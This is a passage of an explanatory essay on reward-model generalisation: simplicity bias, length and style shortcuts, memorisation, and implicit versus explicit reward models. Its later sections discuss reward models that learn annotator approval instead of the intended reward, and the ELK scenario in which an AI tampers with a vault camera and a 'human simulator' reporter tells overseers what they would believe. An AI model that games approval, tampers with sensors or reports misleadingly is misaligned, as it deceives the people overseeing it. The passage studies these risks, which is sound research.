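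Results are similar for other measures of complexity. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes work by Rahaman and colleagues in which networks learned smooth, slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, offer a theory of how long each stage takes. Their measure, the leap, is roughly the largest number of new input variables that a network must combine at once to make progress. If each variable affects the answer separately, the leap is 1. If the answer depends on three variables jointly, and knowing only one or two of them doesn't help predict it, the leap is 3. For inputs with d variables, they conjecture that training time grows roughly as d raised to the leap, or as d² if the leap is below 2. With 1,000 variables, that is on the order of a million steps for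 a leap of 1 and a billion for a leap of 3. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks under extra assumptions. The theory suggests that a reward model will learn to use a cue like length, which predicts the label on its own, long before it learns a judgement that depends on several details of a response together.

### A reward with two features

A small example shows how this works in a reward model. Suppose the model scores each response with two features:

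r = w_q × quality + w_l × length

In every training pair, the preferred response is 1 unit better and 3 units longer. The score difference, or margin, is m = w_q + 3w_l, and the Bradley–Terry loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). A model can fit these labels perfectly using only quality or only length.

If p is the predicted chance that the preferred response wins and η is the step size, each step of gradient descent changes the weights (w_q, w_l) by

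η(1 − p) × (1, 3)

The length weight always moves three times as far as the quality weight, because a given change in it affects the margin three times as much. If both weights start at zero, the length weight stays three times as large as the quality weight throughout training.

This is a special case of a theorem by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. When a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution. To find that direction, take the smallest weights that give every pair a margin of at least 1. Here that means minimising w_q² + w_l² subject to w_q + 3w_l ≥ 1, and the answer is

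(w_q, w_l) = (1, 3) / (1² + 3²) = (0.1, 0.3)

Suppose the preferred response is 1 unit better in quality and 3 units longer, and a linear reward model must score it higher by a margin of 1. Weights of 0.1 on quality and 0.3 on length achieve this, with quality contributing 0.1 to the margin and length contributing 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The squares of these weights sum to 0.1, while a model that used only quality would need a weight of 1, which has a square of 1. The reward that relies mostly on length is therefore simpler by the weight-norm measure.

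Suppose that in a new pair the better answer is 1 unit better but 3 units shorter. Its score minus the worse answer's is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model gives it only a 31% chance of winning. More training makes this worse. If both weights grow fivefold, the difference becomes −4 and the chance falls to 2%.

### When length is only mostly reliable

Suppose instead that the preferred response is 3 units longer in 90% of pairs and 3 units shorter in the other 10%, but still 1 unit higher in quality in every pair. If the weights start at zero, the first gradient step is proportional to the average feature difference. That average is 1 for quality and 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 for length, so the first step still increases the weight on length more than the weight on quality.

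The maximum-margin solution is very different. The weights now have to satisfy both w_q + 3w_l ≥ 1 and w_q − 3w_l ≥ 1, and the smallest that do are w_q = 1 and w_l = 0. Length no longer affects the reward, but gradient descent takes a long time to reach this solution. The table shows approximate weights for a step size of 0.1, with the gradient averaged over all pairs at each step.

| Steps | Quality weight | Length weight | Score difference when length conflicts with quality |
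|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −1.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.5 | about 0 |
| 330,000 | 9.9 | 0.37 | 8.8 |

For roughly the first 100 steps, the model wrongly ranks every pair in which length and quality conflict, yet its 90% accuracy on held-out data would look good. After that, the quality weight keeps growing while the length weight settles near 0.37, so length's relative influence shrinks. Even after 330,000 steps, length still supplies a tenth of the margin in pairs where the two features agree. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives the general convergence rate, which is proportional to 1/log(t) after t steps.

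Stopping early can therefore leave a reward model relying on a shortcut that its training data contradict. Soudry and colleagues argue that the slow convergence helps explain why further training can help after the training error reaches zero, even if the validation loss is rising. But longer training also makes a large network more likely to memorise mislabelled pairs, so developers often stop early.

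The correction takes longer when conflicting pairs are rarer. If only one pair in 10,000 conflicts, the same model needs about 200,000 steps before it ranks such pairs correctly. If no pairs conflict, neither longer training nor more data of the same kind can help. The developer has to collect comparisons in which the better answer is the shorter one, or add some other assumption about which feature matters.

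Real reward models are not linear in two features, but related results hold for deep networks. *Position* (2026) cites a proof that the maximum-margin result extends to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. It also cites experiments on image classifiers in which the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing after training error reached zero.

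### Networks can ignore the harder cue entirely

In the linear example, quality still contributes a tenth of the margin, but a deep network may ignore the harder feature entirely. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020) built synthetic tasks in which several features predicted the label equally well but differed in complexity. In one task, a single cut along the simplest feature separated the two classes, while along each of the other features, the classes alternated across five slabs.

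After training, the researchers scrambled some of the features and measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, the same as guessing. Scrambling all the complex features together left it at 1.0, so the networks had not used them. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and adding more complex features didn't change it.

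Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations like these used semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The bias can also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* reports that it can hurt performance on some groups, even in balanced data, because their examples are more complex for the model. A reward model could similarly be less accurate on some kinds of request than others, even if its training data covered them equally.

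Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks where a weaker bias works better. They replaced ReLU, the standard activation function, with curves optimised for generalisation on each dataset. On image classification this gained almost nothing, and one of the learned curves closely resembled GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU already in wide use. When networks instead had to output the class of the same images as a number, the learned activations gave clear improvements, and the more accurate models computed more complex functions. They also found gains on 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in the input can change the answer abruptly. In cases of shortcut learning, different activations led networks to use different image features.

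It isn't obvious which of these tasks reward modelling resembles most. A reward model outputs a number, but it is trained with a classifier's loss. Some of its judgements change abruptly, such as when one digit of a mathematical answer is wrong, and a strong bias towards smooth functions would probably make those judgements worse.

### What counts as simple depends on the starting representation

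Length dominated the two-feature example only because it varied more. If the developer measures length in units ten times as large, the typical difference falls from 3 to 0.3, and the minimum-norm weights become about 0.92 for quality and 0.28 for length. Quality then supplies 92% of the margin, and the better answer wins by about 0.83 when the two features conflict. The data contain the same information as before, but the model generalises in the opposite way. If every pair has the same feature differences, a feature's share of the margin is its squared difference divided by the sum of all the squared differences.

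In a real reward model, the features are directions in the hidden representation, the list of numbers that the language model computes for a prompt and response. Pretraining largely determines how strongly this representation reflects each property of a response. If accurate and inaccurate responses differ greatly along some direction, a linear layer can use accuracy with small weights. If the representation barely reflects accuracy, training has to build that feature first, and by then the model may already fit the labels using length.

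Razin and colleagues derive the corresponding update for a standard reward model whose hidden representations stay fixed, so that only the final linear layer learns. After one step on a comparison, the score of some other response changes by

η(1 − p) × ⟨h_new, h_preferred − h_rejected⟩

where each h is a hidden representation and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The new response gains score if its representation aligns better with the preferred response than with the rejected one. Its exact words matter only through the representation. A reward model can therefore give a sensible score to a paraphrase that shares no words with its training data, as long as the language model represents the two similarly. When training also updates the rest of the network, extra terms appear that are harder to interpret.

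### Two ways to read a reward from the same model

The read-out, meaning the step that turns the language model's computations into a score, also affects which features are cheap to use. Explicit reward models are the standard design, with a final linear layer. The implicit models mentioned earlier, which come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), have no such layer. They define the score as

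r(x, y) = β × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained language model gives to response y, π_ref is usually the same model before training, and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues looked for the reason that the two types generalise differently after the same training.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. This contradicts a common explanation, which was that an implicit model has a harder task because it raises a response's score by raising its probability, and so might have to learn to do both. To score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one, the model never has to increase the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that almost never produced a correct answer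 before training can still almost never produce one afterwards.

One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Each prompt described a network, the preferred response was a valid route, and the rejected response was an invalid one. Explicit reward models trained from Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, reached a test accuracy of 0.980, and implicit ones reached 0.993. Yet the implicit models generated no correct routes, even for networks in the training set.

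Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit models depend more on the particular words in a response. An implicit model's update multiplies the dot products between representations by coefficients that depend on the tokens. If a new response has the same token as the preferred response, the coefficient is positive, and similar representations raise the new response's score. If the tokens differ but either would be plausible in the other's place, the coefficient is likely to be negative. Two tokens that could fill the same slot compete for probability, so training a model to favour "certainly" can lower the score of "absolutely".

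The effect is easiest to see when every response is a single token and the hidden representations stay fixed. Because the loss compares two responses to the same prompt, the factor that normalises the probabilities cancels, and each training step changes only the output weights for those two tokens. Tokens that never appear in training keep their original weights, so the implicit model gives any two of them equal rewards, and its accuracy on such pairs stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts. By a theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every unseen pair that the maximum-margin solution ranks correctly.

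Real responses are longer and training usually updates the whole network, so Razin and colleagues checked the prediction on the six language models and two datasets described earlier. The table compares the implicit models' average accuracy with the figures already given for the explicit models.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
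| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Different mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones whenever the wording changed but the subject did not. With the mathematics data, their accuracy fell from near perfect to roughly chance on another set of mathematics problems. Their lower score on held-out chat is consistent with this, since those responses resemble the training data in meaning but use different words. When the subject changed, the implicit models did about as well as the explicit ones or better.

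Razin and colleagues also ruled out two other differences between the designs as the cause of the gap. It remained when they trained explicit models on the representations of every token in a response, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit score. They do not explain why the implicit models trained on chat were ten points better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code. So reliance on wording cannot be the only difference between the two, and an explicit model is not always the safer choice under distribution shift.

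An earlier comparison was less favourable to implicit models. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on chat, instruction-following and summarisation data, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model did better in 52% of experiments on held-out data from the training source, and in more than 90% on data from other sources. Across five settings with distribution shift, the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

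Lin and colleagues also varied prompts and responses separately. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another they kept the prompts but used responses from a different language model. The explicit models did better in both. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Razin and colleagues, because Lin and colleagues' main experiments did not cover code or mathematical reasoning, where the implicit models did well. The training also differed, with one pass over the data for the explicit models and two passes at a lower learning rate for the implicit ones.

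The choice of read-out also affected the policies that Lin and colleagues trained. They started from a small chat model trained with DPO and ran two more rounds, in which a reward model labelled the policy's new responses. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

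## Which simple cues reward models rely on

Length is the best-studied shortcut in reward models for language. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three helpfulness datasets, then replaced each one with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, policies trained on the length reward beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for policies trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, a dataset of synthetic conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may be biased towards longer responses.

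Singhal and colleagues also found that people had preferred the longer response in most of the training pairs that the reward models ranked most confidently. When a reward model was confident but wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer response higher.

### Cues in current reward models

Researchers have since found many other cues. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence, agreement with the user, the position of an answer, the style of particular language models, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. It cites *One Bias After Another* (2026), an audit of five reward models, as evidence that such biases persist in state-of-the-art models.

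Some of these cues partly reflect what people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for long answers. A correlation between score and length therefore does not by itself show that a reward model is making a mistake.

A better test uses pairs in which the better response has the plainer style, as in the hard setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models (*BiasReducer*, 2026). *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance in this setting. A model that relied only on style would get nearly every pair wrong, so accuracy near 50% probably means that both style and substance affect the models' rewards.

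In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead changed one feature at a time. A language model rewrote responses to make them longer or vaguer, or to add list formatting, jargon or flattery. It then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair were model rewrites. The researchers scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the same data, and compared the rankings with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature.

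The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs for list formatting, and they favoured flattering responses about as often as people did. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the data. For example, when only one response in a training pair contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. But a reward model could disagree with people about jargon without magnifying this imbalance. A Bradley–Terry model that matched the 54.4% figure exactly would give jargon a bonus of log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. This bonus would rarely change the order of an ordinary pair, but the model would always prefer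 the response with jargon when a pair differed in nothing else. Even a bonus this small can do harm, because a policy can add jargon without changing the rest of its response.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, asked which training pairs a reward model has to memorise and which it can rank correctly by generalising from others. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares models that trained on a pair with models that did not:

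memorisation = average P(correct order), pair in training data − average P(correct order), pair held out

Suppose models that trained on a pair give the preferred response a 90% chance of winning on average, while models that never saw the pair give it 35%. The difference is 0.55, so the models mostly memorised this pair. If the figures were 95% and 93%, the difference would be 0.02, because the models had learned the right order from the other training pairs. A pair at 30% and 28% would also have a difference of 0.02, although the models get it wrong whether or not they trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore also analysed the two averages separately.

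The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets. Each preference pair appeared in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets. The researchers kept each user's pairs together so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out one.

The first dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs. About 1,400 people from 38 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. The second, Community Alignment, contributed about 137,000 English-language pairs from users in India and the United States. One language model wrote all the responses in this dataset, and users picked their favourite from each set of four.

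The researchers used automated tools to annotate each response with 84 features. These covered length and complexity, emotional tone, politeness, the type of statement, compliance with the request and agreement with the user's framing. They added metadata, such as which language model had written the response, and trained a small neural network to predict the results for each pair from the differences between its two responses. The table gives the share of variance this network explained.

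| Predicted quantity | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| P(correct order), pair in training data | 56% | 63% |
| P(correct order), pair held out | 52% | 38% |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 39% | 33% |

These figures are high for a fairly short list of features, but the features leave more than a third of the variance unexplained in every case. Some of that variance is noise, since each held-out average comes from only five models.

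Reward models did much better on training pairs in which people strongly preferred one response. On held-out pairs, the strength of the preference made much less difference. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that this is a poor use of memory, because an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the close ones. The training loss for the PRISM dataset included the gap between the user's two ratings, which partly accounts for the result there. The same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, whose loss had no such term, though the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from prompts that several users had answered.

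**Dataset artefacts.** In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward models tended to give higher scores to responses from the language models that people liked best. When a user preferred a response from a less popular model, the reward models did somewhat worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they had not.

In Community Alignment, reward models cannot use which language model wrote a response as a cue, because all the responses come from one model. On this dataset, the reward models memorised pairs from users with no education beyond secondary school. These users wrote English as well as the other users did and discussed similar topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. The reward models never received the users' education or the names of the language models, so they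 must have picked up on traces of both in the text.

Model identity is not obviously a simple cue. A program that recognises the styles of 21 language models would be long, but the cue may still be easy to use if the pretrained model already represents those styles distinctly.

**Length and compliance.** In both datasets, length and complexity had at least twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on training pairs. The reward models tended to score the longer and more complex response higher, and had to memorise the cases in which a user preferred the shorter one. They generalised readily to responses that complied with the request, but had to memorise the cases in which users preferred a refusal. In PRISM, they also had to memorise preferences for responses in languages other than English.

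Verhoeven and colleagues checked the length result without relying on their own list of features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which finds recurring patterns in a model's internal representations, on the differences between responses. In PRISM, the most memorised pairs tended to have very short preferred responses, sometimes a single word. Pairs that the models ranked correctly even when held out of training had long, neutral, compliant preferred responses. The patterns in Community Alignment were much less clear.

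A smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on held-out pairs, but neither model is close to the size of the largest reward models. Training for three passes over the data also encouraged memorisation. Validation accuracy peaked after one pass, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The researchers did not intervene on any feature, so their results are associations and may not reflect what causes the scores.

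### A crude rule with a list of exceptions

A reward model can memorise its training labels and still use a simple rule to rank new pairs. Suppose a dataset has 57,900 pairs, about as many as PRISM, and people prefer the longer response in 60% of them. A reward model could fit every label by scoring length and storing the exceptions. The length rule takes about 160 bits, as in the earlier example, while recording which pairs are exceptions takes about 0.97 bits per pair, or roughly 56,000 bits in total. None of the stored exceptions apply to a new pair, so the model would rank its responses by length alone.

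Suppose a reward model ranks responses by length, with memorised exceptions for some training pairs. A full description of the model is long because it must list the exceptions, but the model's out-of-distribution behaviour is simple because only the length rule applies there. Measures of the whole network, such as the weight norm, would include the exceptions and could make the model look complex. Training it to be simpler might remove the exceptions but leave the length rule, so its rankings of new pairs would not improve.

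Under minimum description length, storing the exceptions has no benefit, because the list takes as many bits as it saves. The list takes about 56,000 bits, and so does sending the labels to a receiver that has only the length rule, with 60% confidence in every pair. The ordinary training loss doesn't count the bits needed to store the exceptions, so a network that trains for long enough will memorise them anyway.

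The features in Verhoeven and colleagues' analysis leave 48% of the variance in held-out results unexplained for PRISM and 62% for Community Alignment, so crude rules may account for only part of what real reward models do on new inputs. A memorised exception may also affect the scores of similar responses.

### When the right style depends on the prompt

A rule like "longer is better" does not depend on what the user asked for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the prompt determines which style is right. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same task, which differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response has its own prompt, written to make it the best of the four. In one item, a terse, formal response is best when the user wants a definition of armed robbery for legal documents, and a long, casual one is best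 when the user wants an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

Every response is right for its own prompt and wrong for the other three. Barring ties, a reward model that ignores the prompt will therefore rank exactly 50% of pairs correctly and pick the best of the four responses exactly 25% of the time, whichever cue it uses.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including general language models prompted to act as judges. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a standard reward model with 8 billion parameters. The highest best-of-four accuracy was 49.27%, from the much larger Qwen3-235B, which ranked all four responses at once, and the Skywork model was close behind at 49.16%. Among the standard reward models, RM-Mistral-7B had the lowest scores, with 50.01% pairwise and 25.15% best-of-four, about what either random guessing or a rule that ignored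 the prompt would achieve.

The best models clearly respond to the prompt, so they can't be relying on a fixed cue such as length alone. Their errors might occur because they identify the style the prompt requires but still overweight length, or because they fail to identify that style. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Checking whether the errors favour longer responses would help, since the tersest responses average 528 tokens and the most verbose 1,117.

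Each prompt also has two paraphrases. The Skywork model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings 57.95% of the time, compared with 16.34% for Qwen3-235B. A rule that ignored the prompt would give the same ranking every time, so high consistency is reassuring only if accuracy is also high.

RMGAP also evaluated an explicit and an implicit reward model from the same Tulu 3 family. The explicit model had a pairwise accuracy of 62.68%, compared with 55.38% for the implicit model. This fits the earlier finding that implicit models depend more on the particular words in a response, although RMGAP did not test whether that explains the gap.

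Language models wrote the responses and the tailored prompts, and did most of the quality control. Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% of the data by hand. Real users might not always choose the response labelled correct in the benchmark.

### Simplicity bias or bad data?

A reward model can favour long or agreeable replies because of simplicity bias, biased or noisy labels, or training data that lack the right comparisons. Most of the measurements above do not separate these causes.

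Biased labels best explain some failures. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model with a separate weight for each item in a rubric, fitted to the judgements of Gemma, a Google language model. Gemma was given a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. A more complex reward model would probably have learned the same preference, because the labels contained it. The preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found has a similar origin. Annotators had chosen the structured response in 65.5% of training pairs where only one was structured, and the people in the later test mostly agreed with the annotators.

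Missing comparisons are a different problem. Singhal and colleagues tested for one version of it by discarding training pairs until, for any given difference in length, the preferred response was as likely to be shorter than the rejected one as longer. If the reward models had learned to use length only because the data were unbalanced, the link between length and score should have disappeared. The correlations below are across eight responses to the same prompt. Stack is a dataset of technical questions with labels from upvotes.

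| Dataset | Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | Correlation of score with length | Correlation after balancing | Reward model accuracy | Accuracy after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT and Stack, the link between length and score disappeared, so the imbalance probably caused most of it. On RLCD the link barely changed, which makes simplicity bias a more plausible explanation there. But RLCD's preferred and rejected replies came from a language model given different instructions for each, such as to be unhelpful for the rejected ones. A reward model that learned to recognise helpful content could still give longer replies higher scores, because they usually contain more of it.

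Noise in the labels may also help explain the WebGPT figures. Always choosing the longer response matches the annotators' preference only 55.7% of the time, yet length had a correlation of 0.72 with the reward model's score. The model was only 61.5% accurate, so there may have been little else it could learn. When annotators often disagree, a subtle rule is hard to detect, and a weak but consistent cue can dominate the scores even without a strong bias towards simplicity.

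Simplicity bias would be the best explanation if a reward model followed a crude cue even though its training data included enough reliable counterexamples to teach it a better rule. The two-feature example showed that this can happen early in training even with perfect labels. The closest evidence from real reward models comes from Verhoeven and colleagues, whose training data included many pairs in which people preferred a short reply or a refusal. The reward models memorised these pairs without learning when such replies are better. However, some of those labels may have been slips or personal quirks, and a model can only fit a slip by memorising it because slips follow no general rule.

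A controlled experiment could show whether bad data explains why reward models favour length. Researchers could label responses with a known rule, such as preferring short replies when the prompt asks for brevity and long ones otherwise, then vary the number of counterexamples and the amount of noise separately. If reward models still favoured length after training on many clean counterexamples, bad data could not be the reason.

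## Whether the intended reward is the simplest fit to flawed feedback

Annotators make mistakes, so some labels in any large preference dataset contradict the intended reward. Developers may hope that training recovers the intended reward anyway, for a reason described in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026). If feedback comes close enough to rewarding what people value, the simplest fit to the data may be the intended behaviour. Reproducing the mistakes would take extra detail, which simplicity bias discourages.

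This argument depends on the annotators' mistakes being irregular. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a short rule can describe them. A reward function that predicts what annotators will approve of, regardless of whether they are right to approve, then fits both the wrong labels and the right ones.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and in 10% of them the worse response contains a made-up citation. The intended reward ranks these pairs correctly. A second function, the approval reward, is identical except that it prefers the response with the made-up citation. Suppose this exception takes 200 bits to describe.

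Under minimum description length, a function that gets a share e of the labels wrong costs its own description plus about

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per comparison, or 0.469 bits when e is 10%. The table gives the totals for three kinds of annotator. It leaves out the description of the intended reward, because both functions contain it.

| How the annotators err | Intended reward | Approval reward |
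|---|---|---|
| They mislabel a random 10% of pairs | 4,690 bits | 7,001 bits |
| They always fall for the made-up citation | 4,690 bits | 200 bits |
| They always fall for it, and also flip 20% of all labels at random | 8,267 bits | 7,419 bits |

In the first two cases the annotators are wrong equally often, but the simplest explanation of their labels differs. When mistakes are random, the approval reward gets 18% of labels wrong and takes longer to describe. No other rule would do much better than the intended reward, because random mistakes can't be described much more briefly than by listing them. When annotators are always fooled by the citation, the approval reward needs no corrections.

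More data of the same kind widens the gap in each case. With systematic mistakes, the approval reward has the smaller total after about 430 comparisons. This would take about 2,500 comparisons if made-up citations appeared in only 1% of pairs. With random noise added, as in the third case, it takes about 1,900.

Real feedback probably contains both kinds of mistake, and agreement between annotators is a poor guide to their proportions. Two annotators misled by the same citation agree with each other, so systematic mistakes can raise the agreement rate.

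Training does not minimise these totals exactly, but if simplicity bias works roughly like minimum description length, it reduces the effect of random mistakes in the feedback and increases the effect of systematic ones.

### When the truth is harder to describe than the judgement

In the citation example, the approval reward contains the whole intended reward. But a reward model might predict approval without representing what people want at all, and the approval reward and the intended reward could then have very different description lengths.

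Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that no short description captures everything people care about, and that leaving out one part could ruin the result. For example, a system whose description of human values left out only the dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever. If he is right, the intended reward takes a long program to write in any ordinary programming language, and a simplicity prior that does not draw on existing knowledge of people assigns it a very low probability.

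Predicting approval may be easier than predicting the intended reward, because approval depends only on what evaluators notice. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions that should score well. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would still approve because the footage would look fine.

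Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter can use the predictor's internal calculations, which must reflect any tampering in order to predict the footage. People can label only the cases they understand, and two very different reporters fit those labels:

- The direct translator finds the facts in the predictor's calculations and puts them into human terms.
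- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened. When tampering fools people, only the direct translator reports it. A single mistaken label gives the human simulator the better fit, because it reproduces the mistake. If every label is correct, both fit the labels equally well, and the outcome depends on which one training favours.

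Either the direct translator or the human simulator could have the shorter description. The predictor might record what is at every position in space, for example, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator needs a conversion for every such concept, while the human simulator needs only the actions, the footage and a model of how people reason. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the hardest cases as those in which the AI system's model of the world is so different from ours that the translation is very complex, and the human model is simpler than the AI system's.

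If the human simulator has a shorter description than the intended reward, it has the smaller total even with perfect labels. If its description is 20,000 bits longer and people make systematic mistakes in 10% of labels, the simulator has the smaller total after about 43,000 labels. Some of the six public preference datasets mentioned earlier are larger than that.

Changing the measure of simplicity may not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that work with many predictors. The human simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way, so the penalty should favour the direct translator, which depends on details of one predictor. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising its predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. Memorising the predictor takes few bits if it has a short description, such as a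 few physical laws that apply to a huge number of atoms.

Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary more without being more honest. If the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this randomised reporter is too.

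These are worst-case arguments, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training will usually produce a human simulator. They find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer questions, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. They want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, and Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

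### Pretraining lowers the cost of both

A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal about what people value. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model able to write complicated code should also have a good idea of whether the code does what the user asked. Feedback then only has to draw out a concept the model already has. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim, because description length depends on whether the language used for the description already includes a model of what people value.

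The same knowledge also makes approval simple to describe. A model that has read a lot of human writing has probably learned how people misjudge things, including how they respond to confidence and flattery. Suppose it takes 300 bits to pick out "this response is good" and 350 bits to pick out "a hurried annotator would prefer this response". If annotators make systematic mistakes in 10% of pairs, about 110 comparisons are enough to cancel the intended reward's 50-bit advantage. Pretraining therefore weakens the objection that the intended reward is too complex to learn, but it doesn't stop systematic mistakes from favouring approval.

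### Strong models with weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether a capable model can learn more from flawed labels than the labels contain. They trained a small language model on correct labels and used its predictions to label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those predictions, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure was

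performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The larger models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. Across 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half. On reward modelling, which used comparisons from ChatGPT's training data, the larger models usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues leave the reason for this difference open.

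The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward modelling task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave theoretical support for limiting training to prevent overfitting to the supervisor's labels.

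Burns and colleagues also compared different kinds of mistake at the same error rate, which is close to the comparison in the table above. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly. The student did little better than its supervisor, but it became substantially more accurate than its labels when the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones.

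In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made copying trivial. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

A loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor, can reduce the copying. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding this term raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It was much less effective when the supervisor was trivial to copy, with an average recovery of 4.6%.

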